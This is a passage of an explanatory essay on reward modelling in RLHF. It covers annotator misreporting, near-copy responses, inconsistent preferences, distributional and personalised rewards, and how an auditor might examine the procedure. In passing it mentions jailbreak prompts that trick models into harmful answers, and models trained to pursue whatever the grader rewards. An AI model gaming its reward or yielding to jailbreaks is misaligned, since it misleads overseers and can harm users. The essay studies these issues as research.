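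The annotators can also change the result by misreporting their rankings. If the 60 per cent claim to rank the responses A, C, B, the average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so their favourite, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward such misreporting. Annotators can therefore manipulate the learning procedure even if the machine does nothing to influence it.

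A can also overtake B without anyone lying. Suppose the language model that writes the candidate responses produces three near-copies of A, and annotators choose between copies at random. B still beats C every time, but it now faces four versions of A and beats each only 40 per cent of the time, so its average win rate falls to 0.52. Each version of A averages 0.54, so A leads. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness. They fix it by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then divide roughly the weight that one response would have had. If the four versions of A shared a single response's weight, B would lead again.

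In a test of their method, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model describe Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit scored descriptions of romance highest on the original data, but descriptions of art highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit hardly changed. The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how often copies distort real reward models. The method also requires a designer to define the distance between responses, which includes deciding whether two answers that give the same advice in different tones are copies.

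These examples let the reward model score each response separately. A real model has to score billions of responses with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. The survey describes a theorem showing that a model restricted in this way can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

### What the answers record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often lack the firm rankings assumed so far, and that researchers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. At one end of the range they describe are answers with no opinion behind them, which people give because somebody asked. Next come preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, as many did in the survey about communist journalists. At the other end are stable preferences.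 Some answers are also measurement errors, for instance when the annotator misread the task.

The evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two wordings of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor, giving one 100 and the other 0.

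Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which two identical items received different scores. They classified 25 as having no preference behind them, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference, partly by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. Because they selected the cases for their differing scores, the proportions describe inconsistent answers and are weak evidence about answers in general.

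People may find it easier to choose between two responses than to score them, but their choices are inconsistent too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

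If annotators' inconsistency were random, it would average out over enough of them, but Ghafouri and colleagues found a pattern in it. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Consistency doesn't make annotators right, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

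The paper proposes four tests: ask the same question later, reword it, change the order of the options, and check whether a person takes the same position on related questions. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four, as will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". To find such disagreement, researchers have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

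A defender of the standard approach could give each annotator their own level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the cases need different treatment. If someone has no preference, the designer should discard or discount the answer, and if the answer depends on the wording, the designer should improve the question. This reply seems right, and it matters for the hidden-reward view because a noise term assumes an underlying preference, and for a greeting there may be none.

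Annotators may also find both responses acceptable, which a forced choice cannot record. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so a procedure that kept only the winner would discard an acceptable answer. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But the participants accepted 65 per cent of all the responses, and if they had done so at random, at least two responses would still have had majority support for about 80 per cent of the prompts. The 79 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of shared cultural perspectives, although it does show how often keeping a single winner leaves out an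 acceptable answer.

### Adding the annotator to the model

Someone who holds the hidden-reward view can accept all this and say that the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified because it leaves out a variable, the annotator's type or context. They can then treat that variable as hidden too and infer it along with the reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the model's input did not include which criterion had been used. In one version of the method, differences between responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was fitted to the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent for the two combined. A designer could take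 the lower combined figure as a sign that the data lacked information that had affected the judgements.

The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one on 25 per cent of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so on 13 per cent, and was almost as accurate about helpfulness. Using the low end gives the harsher judgement more weight, so it is a choice about how to combine the two standards.

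Comparisons alone can't determine the spread of these distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average score and every spread leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged. They prove that two more labels per response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar, are enough to determine both the averages and the spreads. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale depended on those models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions of any shape, and finds that they have several peaks more often where annotators disagree more.

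Another approach learns several complete reward functions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each function a weight, so that the weighted share of functions preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They do not claim to recover the real types of annotator, because once a dataset drops the annotators' identities, many different populations fit it. Suppose that half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The natural compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, but a designer cannot tell from the pooled data which population answered.

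Linking two answers from the same person would help distinguish the two populations, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population but prefers C to B in the second. More generally, the 2026 survey reports that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types under mild conditions.

Other researchers give each user their own reward. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a method called LoRe, which writes user u's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared components:

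$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, v_k(y)$$

All users share the components v, which might correspond to brevity or warmth, and differ only in their weights w. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to infer a new person's reward from examples without retraining. For a simple one-layer model, they prove that inferring it from choices alone can leave an error even with unlimited examples. Adding response times reduces this error, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

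Personal rewards also avoid a fault in pooled ratings. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a scale from 0 to 100 differently, so a model fitted to all of them describes an average rater who matches no actual person. But a personal reward is only as good as the preferences it is fitted to, and a model of the annotator who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 would fit noise.

### Someone must still combine the types

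In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, only one mix of rankings fits the comparisons, so a model with hidden types could recover both groups perfectly. The designer would then know every annotator's ranking and could still choose among several rules:

| Rule | Response |
|---|---|
| Fit one reward to the pooled comparisons | B |
| Take a majority vote on each pair, then fit | A |
| Avoid any group's last choice | B |
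| Pick a group at random, in proportion to its size | A 60 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent |
| Give each person their own favourite | A for the 60 per cent, B for the 40 per cent |

The last rule often avoids the problem for tone or length, but not when the answer affects other people. We would not want a model to explain how to sabotage a reactor to users who rate such requests as harmless. Halpern and colleagues' survey also cites concerns that personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

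A designer who wants to maximise average reward needs to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which raises the same difficulty as adding up the scores of the two Bobs. One response is to choose the rule with the lowest distortion, which is the survey's term for the worst possible ratio of the highest achievable average reward to the average reward the rule achieves. If annotators follow the Boltzmann rule, the distortion of the pooled fit grows at least in proportion to beta. A "maximal lottery", a random choice among responses that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head votes, has a distortion of at most about half of beta, and no rule that sees one anonymous comparison per annotator can do better. In the example, the maximal lottery always picks A. The guarantee is about hidden rewards that nobody has to know, but a designer still has to decide that average reward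 is the right goal.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) makes explicit who combines the types. Its method learns a personalised reward model for each potential member of a jury, then adds a democratic filtering stage and a stage that adapts the jury. Somebody still has to choose the jury's rules.

### What an auditor would examine

An auditor who holds the hidden-reward view would first ask whose reward the model should estimate. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

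The researchers who built InstructGPT had the first role in mind when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. The auditor could test such a model against the researchers' judgements of new responses. If annotators provide evidence, the auditor would check their expertise, or whether they represent the community whose opinion the company wants. If they have authority, their decision settles the matter, as a vote does, and there may be no earlier answer for the reward model to match. The procedure view fits this third role better, and the auditor would ask whether the company chose the annotators fairly and could overrule them.

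The first auditor would also test the assumption that disagreement is noise. In the worked example, the fitted ranking predicts 67 per cent of individual choices correctly. The other third could be slips or firm preferences, so the auditor would put the same questions to the same people again. Slips should change more often than firm preferences.

An auditor who starts from the procedure would vary each step and see whether the ranking changes. The auditor could add near-copies of a response, take majority votes before the fit, or remove inconsistent annotators. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest using conditions from voting theory as an "audit vocabulary", such as the condition that a response everybody prefers should score higher. The auditor would also replace the language model on which the reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value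 Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models differ in their values even when researchers control for the preference data, so some of what a reward model favours does not come from its annotators.

Either auditor should also examine the finished language model, since training can magnify small differences in reward and can produce models that pursue whatever the grader rewards. The standard formula for the trained model multiplies each response's original probability by e to the power of beta times its reward, where beta now measures how strongly training favours higher reward. If beta is 10, B's reward advantage of 0.31 multiplies the odds of B over A by more than 20, even though most annotators prefer A.

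Both audits need records that companies may not have. Without annotator identities, nobody can tell which answers in a dataset came from the same person, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.
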